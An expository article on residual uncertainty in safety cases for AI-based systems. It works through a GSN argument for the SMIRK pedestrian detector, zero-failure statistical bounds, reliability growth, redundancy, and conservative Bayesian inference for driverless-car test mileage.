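# Residual uncertainty in safety arguments: belief functions and the statistical limits of evidence for AI-based systems

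## Safety arguments and the kinds of doubt they leave

A safety argument is a structured line of reasoning from evidence and assumptions to the claim that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Together with its evidence, it forms a safety case, which *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines as a "comprehensive, defensible, and valid justification" of safety for a given application in a defined operating environment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose rules require one. Engineers now also write safety cases for components that learn their behaviour from examples, such as the software that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images.

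No safety argument removes all doubt. Developers can run only finitely many tests, the tests may differ from the conditions of use, and somebody has to judge whether the results are enough to support the claim. Residual uncertainty is the doubt about the claim that remains after an assessor has considered all the evidence. Statisticians measure part of it by calculating how often a system could still fail, given the tests it has passed. Other researchers use belief functions, which are similar to probabilities but let an assessor leave some support uncommitted instead of dividing all of it between a claim and its denial.

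### A small argument for a pedestrian detector

Engineers often draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six core elements. A goal is a claim. A strategy describes how sub-goals support the goal above them, and a solution points to an item of evidence. Context fixes the scope of a claim, a justification gives the author's reason for a choice, and an assumption is "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Arrows join the elements and may not form a loop, so no goal can support itself.

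*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network (a mathematical function whose many adjustable values are set by training on example images) decides whether the object ahead is a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then rejects images that look unlike the training data. The full case rests on 34 documents, data sets and other artefacts. The table below reduces it to a few elements and adds assumption A1, which a real car would need but a system confined to its simulator does not.

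| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal G1 | The detector is acceptably safe for emergency braking |
| Context C1, for G1 | Single-lane rural roads, clear daylight, at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian |
| Strategy S1, under G1 | Argue over two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and braking when there is none |
| Assumption A1, for S1 | Simulated images represent what the camera will see on the road |
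| Assumption A2, for S1 | No other hazard matters |
| Goal G2, under S1 | Within 50 m, the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians |
| Goal G3, under S1 | Within 80 m, it reports a false pedestrian in at most 0.1% of images |
| Solution Sn1, under G2 | Test on 92,592 images: 2,927 misses (3.2%) |
| Solution Sn2, under G3 | Test on 158,066 images: 23 false reports (0.015%) |

Both results beat their targets, but the argument also depends on G2 and G3, if true, being sufficient for G1. The diagram records this only as its author's assertion. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of the argument, so a reader still has to check every connection in it.

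### Where doubt enters

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) uses a scheme that Richard Hawkins and colleagues proposed in 2011 to review safety arguments. The reviewer checks whether the evidence is trustworthy, whether the conclusion follows from it, and whether the assumed context holds.

The 3.2% miss rate in Sn1 does not quite measure what Sn1 claims, because it divides the misses by all images within 50 metres, including some that show no pedestrian. Over the 87,012 images that do show one, the detector missed 3.4%, a harmless difference against a limit of 7%. The average also hides much higher miss rates for partly hidden pedestrians. Among 1,031 such images, the neural network alone missed 16%, and adding the anomaly detector raised this to 22%. Sn2 is weak because only 3% of the whole verification set consists of images without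 a pedestrian, whereas a real country road is empty of pedestrians most of the time.

Even if the evidence were perfect, G1 might not follow, because G2 counts images, while a person's safety depends on a whole encounter with the car, during which the camera takes many images. The 7% of permitted misses might do no damage if they were spread singly across all encounters, but if they always fell on the same few people, the system would never detect them. Borg and colleagues cover part of this gap with a further requirement on runs of five consecutive images. They also ran 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations to cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK began to brake at the first possible moment in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it drove at 16 metres per second, and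 braking barely slowed it.

Gaps in inference are easy to overlook in a diagram that reads well. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) translates an argument about locating pedestrians into formal proof obligations. Attempting the proof exposed claims and mathematical concepts that the argument needed but lacked.

The remaining source of doubt is the context. Rain, dusk or a second pedestrian takes the car outside C1, where the argument gives no support. A1 is more troubling because a GSN assumption applies to everything beneath the element it is attached to. If A1 is false, Sn1 and Sn2 both stop being evidence about real roads, however many images they contain. Borg and colleagues report that their simulated scenes barely varied apart from moving clouds and contained only what someone had scripted.

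### Chance, ignorance and doubt about the argument

Some doubt comes from chance in the world. Even if we knew that a detector misses exactly one pedestrian in a thousand, we could give only the odds that it will miss the next one, and more testing would not improve that prediction.

In practice nobody knows the true failure rate. An assessor estimates it from a finite number of trials, and the true rate may lie some way above or below the estimate. More trials reduce this ignorance.

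Doubt about the argument is different because more data of the same kind does not reduce it. A million extra simulator images would let us estimate the failure rate in the simulator precisely, but A1 would remain as doubtful as before. A different kind of evidence would help, such as a comparison of simulated and real footage.

Burton and Herd order such doubts on a four-level scale taken from the economist Sheila Dow. Level 1 is randomness in reality itself. Level 2 is uncertainty that a probability or a statistical interval can express. Level 3 concerns how complete the relevant evidence is, and level 4 concerns whether anyone understands the structure that produces the events. Chance belongs to level 1, ignorance of the failure rate to level 2, and doubt about the argument mostly to levels 3 and 4. Numbers become less useful as the levels rise, until only qualitative judgement remains.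 Burton and Herd see the greatest danger of a gap between the measured failure rate and the rate in use at levels 3 and 4, so even a very narrow interval in a test report does not rule out such a gap.

### The statistical vocabulary

The failure probability per demand is the chance that a system fails on any one occasion when it is needed. A detector that misses one in a thousand pedestrians on a collision course has a failure probability of 0.001 per demand. For systems that run continuously, engineers instead state a failure rate per hour or per mile.

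The operational profile is the probability distribution of the situations that the system meets in use. Partly hidden pedestrians appear in about 0.5% of SMIRK's verification images. If the unchanged neural network were used on a real road where they made up 10% of the images, a miss rate of 16% would mean that they alone contributed 0.016 to the failure probability per image. That is about nine times the 0.0018 measured for the same network, without the anomaly detector, in the test within 50 metres.

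A prior is the probability that an assessor gives to a claim before seeing the test results. Suppose an assessor thinks that a detector misses either one pedestrian in 1,000 or one in 100, and gives each possibility a prior of 0.5. The detector then gets through 300 independent encounters without a miss. The better detector would manage this with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, about 0.74, and the worse one with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, about 0.05. Bayes' rule weighs each prior by how well the possibility predicted the result:

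(0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.94

The posterior confidence of 0.94 is the probability that the claim is true, given the prior beliefs and the evidence. It depends on whether the assessor was right to consider only those two possibilities.

In classical statistics, a confidence level describes a method rather than an individual claim. If a method of setting bounds has a confidence level of 95%, about 95% of its bounds will hold over many repeated uses. People often misread this as a 95% probability that a particular detector meets its bound.

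### Residual risk and residual uncertainty

Residual risk is the harm still expected from a system after its makers have taken safety measures. It is easy to confuse with doubt about how large that harm is.

Suppose detector A missed one pedestrian in 1,000 independent test encounters and detector B missed 100 in 100,000. Both have an estimated failure probability of 0.001, or ten missed pedestrians over the next 10,000 encounters, so their estimated residual risk is the same. But a standard 95% confidence interval for A runs from 0.000025 to 0.0056, or from less than one miss to about 56 in 10,000 encounters. For B it runs from 0.0008 to 0.0012, or from 8 to 12 misses. If the safety claim is "fewer than one miss in 500", B's whole interval lies below that limit, but A's extends above it. A's developers therefore have no good statistical case for the claim, even though their estimate is the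 same as B's.

Risk can also be high when uncertainty is very low, as it would be for a detector that missed 10,000 pedestrians in 100,000 encounters. Burton and McDermid (2023) also distinguish the two. They aim for an acceptable level of residual risk despite residual uncertainties, which developers and regulators should then continue to reduce.

The separation is not complete, though. An assessor who initially treats every failure probability from zero to one as equally likely will calculate an expected failure probability of about 0.002 for A and 0.001 for B. A has had so few tests that high failure rates remain possible, and that possibility raises the expectation. For this assessor, doubt about A increases its expected harm by an amount that depends on the prior.

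### What a learned component lacks

One part of SMIRK is conventional software that passes the camera image on if the predicted time to collision is under four seconds. An inspector can check that rule against the written requirement. Nobody has managed to write an equivalent rule for recognising a pedestrian, and a single high-definition video frame contains over six million numbers. Paterson and colleagues describe machine learning as replacing detailed software specifications with representative data sets, so what the developers want is recorded only as examples. Burton and Herd use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have managed to specify. In their analysis of a pedestrian recogniser, one weakness is that nobody fully understands what counts as a pedestrian.

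A trained network also has no structure that an inspector could check against a specification, even if a complete one existed. Its behaviour is spread over all its adjustable values, and no particular group of them corresponds to a requirement about children or people in dark coats. Tests therefore have to provide evidence that would come partly from inspection in conventional software.

Conventional software also has gaps in its specifications, and Burton and Herd accept that most safety assurance is inductive, reasoning from evidence towards a claim that no one can prove. But these problems are much greater for AI-based systems. The automotive standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without any fault, and learned perception can create such hazards because a detector can run exactly as built and still fail to recognise someone.

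### How complexity produces uncertainty

Burton and Herd start from a contract. For every input *i* that satisfies the assumptions *A*, the output *M(i)* of the model must satisfy a guarantee *G*, for instance that it locates an obstacle to within 20 centimetres. Realistic models will always break such a contract sometimes, so the requirement becomes a probability:

P(G holds | A holds) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, say 0.999, and the operational profile determines how much each input counts. Nobody can compute the left-hand side, so developers measure a failure rate λ on a finite sample in which every item counts equally, check that 1 − λ ≥ AC, and infer that the system meets the criterion in use. Burton and Herd use "assurance gap" for the difference between λ and the failure rate in use, and "assurance uncertainty" for the lack of knowledge about the size of that gap.

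Complexity widens that gap in several ways. A city street contains too many things, and too many people acting independently, for anyone to list the possible inputs or say how often each occurs. The task is also complex, which creates the semantic gap. Developers observe the street through imperfect sensors and sample only a little of it, and the people who label the images make mistakes. Finally, a model flexible enough for such a hard task can react unpredictably to an unfamiliar image or treat two nearly identical images differently, and the probability it assigns to its answer may not match how often it is right.

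Fixing one of these problems tends to lead back to another. To reject unfamiliar images, as SMIRK's anomaly detector does, developers must first define a familiar image, which requires the description of the street that they lacked. In verification tests by Borg and colleagues, rejecting images also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, while cutting false reports within 80 metres from 330 to 23.

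Burton and Herd propose restricting where and how the system operates, continuing to collect observations after release, and relaxing the restrictions as the evidence grows. They think a convincing argument may be possible where the environment is uncertain but engineers understand the system well, or where the network is opaque but its task is simple and well defined. Where environment, task and system are all highly uncertain, they consider such an argument inconceivable with current methods. They base this judgement on definitions and an example rather than measured failures, and they set no threshold for "high" uncertainty, so it is little help with borderline systems. SMIRK is consistent with this judgement, because Borg and colleagues deliberately chose an almost empty rural road in daylight so that they could produce a complete safety case. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025),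 in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, still find gaps between the assurance of AI-based autonomous systems and that of conventional safety-critical ones. They propose extensions to existing practice which, in combination, "may go some way to reducing these gaps".

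## What failure-free testing can and cannot establish

The assessor in the earlier example assumed that only two failure probabilities were possible before seeing the detector complete 300 independent encounters without a miss. Without that assumption, the true value could lie anywhere between zero and one, and a clean record can only make the higher values implausible. Statisticians can calculate how implausible they are, and how many failure-free tests are needed to support a given claim. A modest claim needs a few thousand tests. Supporting the failure rates that aviation regulators ask for would take hundreds of thousands of years of failure-free operation by a single copy of the system.

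### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a system fails on each demand with probability p, so that it succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the demands are independent and p never changes, the probability of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This probability shrinks as p grows. At some value of p it falls to 0.05, and any system worse than that would produce a clean record less than one time in 20. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives the upper bound at a confidence level of 95%:

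p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300 the bound is 0.0099, so the detector's failure-free record supports a claim of "fewer than one miss in 100" but not "fewer than one in 200".

Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, but only for samples of more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the exact bound is 0.095 and the rule gives 0.1.

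At 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the bound becomes about 4.6/n. To support a failure probability of at most 0.001 at that level, a system needs ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 demands without a failure, which rounds up to 4,603. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, took this case from a nuclear reactor's software-based primary protection system, which had to shut the reactor down in an emergency. The utility company offered to demonstrate the 0.001 target to the regulator by running 5,000 simulated demands without a failure. The target was this modest because a simpler secondary system, which used no software, backed up the primary one.

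A test with failures can still support a claim, but a weaker one. With one failure, we again find the p at which a probability falls to 0.05, this time the probability of seeing at most one failure in n demands, (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. With two failures, the sum has a third term.

| Failures in n demands | Upper bound on p at 95% | Upper bound on p at 99% | Demands needed to support p ≤ 0.001 at 99% |
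|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 4.6/n | 4,603 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 6.6/n | 6,636 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 8.4/n | 8,403 |

In a test of 3,000 demands, the first failure raises the 95% bound from 0.0010 to 0.0016, and the second raises it to 0.0021.

### From a bound to a prediction

The people who run a reactor want to know whether its protection will work every time they need it over the coming years. A bound on p does not answer that directly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics to make the prediction. They imagined software that had run for t₀ hours without failing and an observer with no prior opinion about its failure rate. For this observer, the probability that it runs for a further t hours without failing is

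t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability that the software runs for another t hours without failure is one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give even odds of a second thousand, and a 99% chance of a further thousand requires 99,000 failure-free hours beforehand. Even odds of surviving a billion hours require a billion failure-free hours of observation first.

The formula assumes a constant failure rate and one mathematical version of "no prior opinion". Littlewood and Strigini accept that people may dispute that version, but point out that choosing another would not close the gap of several orders of magnitude between the reliability that feasible tests can demonstrate and the reliability required. They add that classical methods give answers within a factor of ten of theirs, unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs.

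The same reasoning applies to demands. Littlewood and Wright treat every failure probability as equally likely before testing, and so require 4,602 failure-free demands, one fewer than the classical calculation. A protection system that passes has a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands without a failure, but only an 82% chance for the next 1,000.

### When the test ends in a failure

No regulator would license a reactor protection system with a known fault, even if the statistics still supported it. The developers therefore have to find and remove the fault and test again, and somebody has to decide how long the next test should be. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test. This looks strict because the software's earlier successes don't count.

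Littlewood and Wright noticed that a failure-free test takes no account of failures in earlier attempts. If developers may repeat a test of 4,603 demands as often as they like, the software will eventually pass, even if they never repair anything. A system whose probability of failure is exactly 1 in 1,000 per demand has a 1% chance of passing on each attempt, and so a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts.

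Their first alternative keeps all the results and sets the total number of demands by the number of failures: 4,602 with none, 6,635 with one, and 8,402 with two. If the system first fails on demand 1,000, the repaired system must complete another 5,635 demands without failure. If it fails on the first demand, the repaired system must complete 6,634. But if it fails on demand 4,602, the last of the test, only 2,033 remain, so a system that fails late faces a shorter second test than its first.

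The second alternative, which Littlewood and Wright prefer, starts from the prediction instead of the bound. Suppose the requirement is a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands. The first test still has 4,602 demands, but the total rises to 9,229 after one failure. Even if the failure comes on the last demand, the next test has 4,627 demands, so failing a test always makes the next one harder.

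Both rules treat the repaired system as having the same failure probability as before. This is pessimistic if the repair only removed a fault, but optimistic if it introduced a new one, which could be far worse than the old one. Littlewood and Wright had no model for that second case. It is the greater worry for a neural network because developers usually repair a network by training it further, which may change its response to any image. The demands it handled before the repair are therefore doubtful evidence about the retrained network.

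### How low the required rates are

The most famous requirement comes from civil aviation, where certain catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion (10⁹) hours of operation. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this figure comes from a goal of less than one accident in ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If about 100 different failure conditions could cause a fatal accident, each may contribute only a hundredth of that rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

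Nuclear engineers usually state a failure probability per demand, because a protection system has to act only in an emergency. A report for the Finnish regulator STUK quotes a national rule that a reactor's emergency shutdown must fail less than once in 100,000 demands. Under British guidelines of the early 1990s, an assessor could not assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for software, whatever the evidence, so designers who needed a lower probability had to add separate protection. The software-based primary protection system at the British reactor Sizewell B needed a failure probability of only one in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) report in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence.

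The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in many industries, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). An informative annex lists how much failure-free history would support each level for software that already exists. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce its table, which includes these figures:

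| SIL | Failure probability per demand | Clean demands at 95% | Clean demands at 99% | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 460 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

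These figures are the zero-failure bounds for the strict end of each band. Given enough time, a team could run 300,000 demands on a simulator, but three billion hours would take a single copy of the system about 340,000 years. The same arithmetic applies to test miles for driverless cars.

### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked how long such a test would take for a flight computer. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or an average of one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. If a system just meets that target, the expected wait for the first failure is about 1.1 million years with one copy under test, 114,000 years with 10 copies running side by side, and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli doubted that anyone could usually afford more than 10 copies.

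Even these times are too short for a sound conclusion, because one failure is too few to estimate a rate well. By the rule of three, supporting the target at 95% confidence would take a failure-free run about three times as long, or roughly 340 years with 10,000 copies.

Testing faster than real time helps only systems that sit idle between inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated the test time for a program that takes a tenth of a second to process each input. If the program normally receives one input a day, testers can skip the idle time and finish in 1.3 years. At ten inputs a second, there is no idle time to skip, so the test again takes 1.1 million years. Flight control software and a car's pedestrian detector are both like the second case.

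### Debugging towards the target

As developers remove the bug behind each failure, the failure rate falls. Reliability growth models extrapolate this improvement, so they might support a claim of a low failure rate without a test long enough to observe that rate.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the removal of the first bug to 0.0008 after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie roughly on a straight line. For a system that receives ten inputs a second, the target of one failure in a billion missions is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, and the line drops below this after 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These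 estimates assume that a line fitted to six points stays straight over a further eleven orders of magnitude.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This happens because some bugs cause failures more often than others. Developers tend to find and remove those bugs first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems which found that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

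### Redundant versions

Hardware engineers build very reliable systems from less reliable parts by installing several copies and taking the majority output. Copies of a program all have the same bugs, so software engineers have separate teams write different versions from the same specification. Suppose that three versions each fail on one input in a million, and that the system fails only when at least two of them fail on the same input. If the versions fail independently, the system fails with probability 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹², per input. At one input a second, that is about one failure in a hundred million hours.

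This calculation holds only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the same three versions could give a system failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour. In the best-known test of this assumption, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, but two or more versions failed on the same input so much more often than expected under independence that Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level.

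One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, whoever writes the program. If two pedestrian detectors each miss a tenth of partly hidden people and nobody else, and one encounter in 100 involves a partly hidden person, each detector has a failure probability of 0.001. If they failed independently, both would miss the same person once in a million encounters. They would instead do so once in 10,000, because all their failures involve partly hidden people.

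Redundancy is still useful. Daniels and Tudor cite Les Hatton, who analyzed the Knight and Leveson data and found that three voting versions were on average five to nine times more reliable than one. A much larger gain is hard to prove. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in ten million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that 100 years of testing would then probably show no joint failure. Anyone who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300. To rule out joint failures directly, testers would have to run the whole system for as long as they would run one without redundancy.

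### Adding up the evidence

A real safety argument rests on more than tests, and several kinds of modest evidence might together support a claim that none supports alone. Littlewood and Strigini considered a company whose development method had produced n successful products in a row. If each product is an independent trial and the assessor knows nothing else about the method, the expected probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the new product misses its target failure rate. An earlier product also counts as a success only if it actually achieved its very low target rate, which is hardly ever known.

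An assessor can use this track record as the starting belief for a Bayesian analysis and then add a long clean test. Littlewood and Strigini expected this to give a better result than starting with no prior belief, but not a dramatically better one. They were also cautious about mathematical proof, because a proof can contain errors, and even a correct one applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. They concluded that combining the evidence would bring assessors little closer to the required levels, because there was too little evidence and better statistics could not make up for that.

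In their 2011 review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini stood by the conclusion that such claims often fall short by several orders of magnitude. They also corrected a common misreading of their earlier paper, that it set a universal limit on how reliable anyone could show software to be, often given as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They had set no such limit and thought it would be absurd to apply one figure to every system. Some nuclear protection software is a few lines of code with no operating system, while air traffic control depends on huge networks of interacting programs. How much an assessor can claim depends on the system, the evidence developers can collect and what engineers already know about similar systems.

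Computers had also become much faster and cheaper in those 20 years, so engineers could simulate far more tests. Littlewood and Strigini argued that other doubts then become more important, such as doubts about the test harness (the equipment and software that feed the system its inputs) and the test oracle (whatever decides if an output is correct).

Such a doubt limits how much confidence testing can provide. Suppose that an assessor gives even odds that a system meets its target and, separately, a 2% chance that the harness or oracle is unable to reveal a failure. After an endless run of clean tests, the system can still miss its target only if the tests were unable to reveal a failure. That combination started with a probability of 0.01, against 0.50 for a system that meets its target, so the assessor's confidence can never rise above 0.50/0.51, or about 98%. After a few thousand tests,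 an assessor who wants more confidence would do better to check the oracle than to run more tests.

Requirements had become stricter. Sizewell B's protection system as a whole needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system of a newer reactor design, the UK EPR, needed 10⁻⁹.

### Whether to put numbers on design faults

If no test can support the required number, one response is to stop assigning such numbers to software, as aviation has largely done. DO-178C, the standard guidance for airborne software, prescribes development and checking activities whose rigour depends on how dangerous a failure would be, and states that following them does not establish a failure rate for the software. Daniels and Tudor defend this approach. They argue that metal parts corrode and crack, so their failures follow statistical patterns, but software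 does not wear out and fails only when circumstances trigger a fault that was there from the start.

They also dispute the assumption that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs. One of their example programs counts its runs and fails when the counter overflows, after 65,535 successes. Another mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing, then fails on 29 February 2020. Just before that failure, the rule of three would put its failure rate below one in 11,000 hours.

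Ladkin replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022) that these examples break the conditions for using the statistics. A valid trial needs a defined starting state, an input and an outcome, and earlier trials must not influence later ones. He described a simplified reactor shutdown device that meets this last condition by resetting all its memory after every shutdown command. The program with the counter does not meet it. Littlewood and Strigini called the leap-year test a textbook mistake, because a program whose behaviour depends on the date needs a proper sample of dates. Ladkin did agree with Daniels and Tudor that nobody should take a figure from the IEC 61508 table without first checking that the software satisfies the table's assumptions.

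The replies are correct about the mathematics, but they assume engineers know which inputs and internal states matter. That assumption is realistic for a shutdown device with one input line. But nobody can list everything that might affect a camera-based detector on a city street, so a test could repeat the leap-year mistake without anyone noticing.

The two sides disagree most sharply about what should replace the numbers. Daniels and Tudor recommend formal methods, in which software tools prove that a program meets its written requirements. They also point to almost 30 years in which no passenger jet was lost because software developed under DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is extraordinarily impressive. They object that citing it is a statistical argument made without statistical analysis, and that much of the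 evidence arrived only after the aircraft had entered service. To apply the record to a new aircraft, its defenders would have to show that earlier systems achieved the required failure rate, that they did so because they followed the guidance, and how likely the next system is to do the same. In their view, a calculation that reveals weak grounds for confidence is useful, because the doubt exists whether or not anyone measures it.

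Their argument is stronger, because any decision to let a system into service implies a judgement about how likely it is to fail, and a stated number can at least be checked. Butler and Finelli had already described the two options left to engineers, and liked neither. Engineers must either accept less demanding requirements or give up on confirming them by experiment.

The aviation record is also little help with learned components, because it covers only software that failed to meet its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, as Daniels and Tudor note, the flight control software implemented its requirements correctly, but those requirements made it push the nose down after a sensor had failed. A pedestrian detector has no complete written requirements against which a tool could prove it correct or an accident investigator could judge its behavior.

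## Adding prior knowledge to test results

An assessor who relies on the zero-failure bound uses only the test results. With Bayes' rule, the assessor can also count earlier evidence, such as a formal proof or the company's record with similar products, and this can cut the testing needed by three quarters or more. But when failures are rare, a feasible test contains little information, so the prior alone can determine the answer.

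### What a convenient prior adds

A realistic prior has to cover every possible failure rate. Suppose that a driverless car has a fatal accident with probability x per mile. It completes n miles without one with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, which for small x is almost exactly e^(−nx). After n such miles, Bayes' rule gives

confidence that the rate is at most p = G / (G + B)

To get G, the assessor multiplies the prior probability of each rate x up to p by e^(−nx) and adds up the results. B is the same sum for the rates above p.

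Hardly anyone can justify a prior probability for every possible failure rate, so analysts often pick a standard curve that makes the calculation easy. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that such a curve can bring in unjustified assumptions. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the rate is at most some very low value ε, and the analyst represents this with an exponential curve. Under that curve, the probability that the rate exceeds 2ε is 0.1², or 1%, and the probability that it exceeds 100ε is 0.1¹⁰⁰. Before the car has been driven at all, the curve therefore implies near certainty that the rate is at most 100ε, although the assessor claimed only 90% confidence in ε. Many observed failures would soon outweigh the choice of curve, but a record with no failures may do little to correct it.

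### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference, which dates from 2011, requires the assessor to state only a prior confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, rather than a full prior distribution. The value of ε is usually the developers' engineering goal. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, so the analyst finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim and reports that confidence.

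For a failure-free record the worst prior is easy to find. The claim is that the rate is at most p, where p is higher than ε. To make the confidence G/(G + B) as low as possible, we want G small and B large. Since e^(−nx) falls as x rises, the belief θ contributes least to G if all of it sits at the highest rate allowed, which is ε. The remaining belief, 1 − θ, belongs somewhere above ε. Any of it between ε and p would add to G, so the worst prior puts it all above p. There it adds most to B if the rate is as low as possible, only just above p. The worst case is therefore

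confidence = θe^(−nε) / (θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−np))

Setting this equal to the required confidence c and solving for n gives the number of failure-free miles:

n = ln[(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the claim that a driverless car is at least as safe as a human driver. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The engineering goal ε is a hundredth of that. For 95% confidence, c/(1 − c) is 19. With θ = 0.9, the logarithm is ln(19/9), or 0.747, and dividing by 1.079 × 10⁻⁸ gives 69 million miles. The table also shows the total distance required if the car has one fatal accident on the way, which requires one more assumption.

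| Prior confidence θ that the goal is met | Miles needed with no fatality | Total miles needed with one fatality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| 0.5 | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 0.1 | 476 million | 1.96 billion |

The failure-free figures for 0.9 and 0.1 match those that Zhao and colleagues published. The classical zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles for the same claim, almost the same as for an assessor who starts with even odds. Being conservative therefore doesn't always mean more testing, since an assessor with strong prior evidence needs a quarter of the classical mileage, while one with weak evidence needs nearly twice as much.

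In the best case, the driving contributes little. At θ = 0.9, the odds in favour of the goal are already 9 to 1, and the 69 million miles only have to raise them to 19 to 1. At θ = 0.95, the formula gives zero miles.

The method also cannot support a claimed failure rate below ε, however many failure-free miles are driven, because the worst-case prior assigns no probability to such rates. Claims just above ε require a great deal of driving. For a rate 10% above the goal, an assessor with θ = 0.9 needs 69 billion miles, compared with 25 billion under the classical bound. The reduction in miles is most useful where the requirements are modest, as in Zhao and colleagues' example of vehicles on farms or industrial sites. If the goal is one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim is one in 1,000, the same assessor needs about 830 failure-free miles instead of 3,000.

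### After the first failure

Analysts first used the method on systems such as nuclear protection software, where a failure stops the test. Driverless cars have accidents, so *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to records that include them.

A single accident changes which prior is worst. The probability of exactly one failure in n miles is proportional to xe^(−nx), which is zero when the failure rate x is zero. An extremely safe car is therefore unlikely to have produced this record, so the worst prior now puts the belief θ at the lowest rate the assessor thinks possible, instead of at ε. If that rate is zero, such a car could not have had the accident, and confidence falls to zero however far the car drives afterwards. The assessor therefore has to state a lowest rate above zero. Zhao and colleagues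 use 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre or an engine can fail on a motorway even if the software is perfect.

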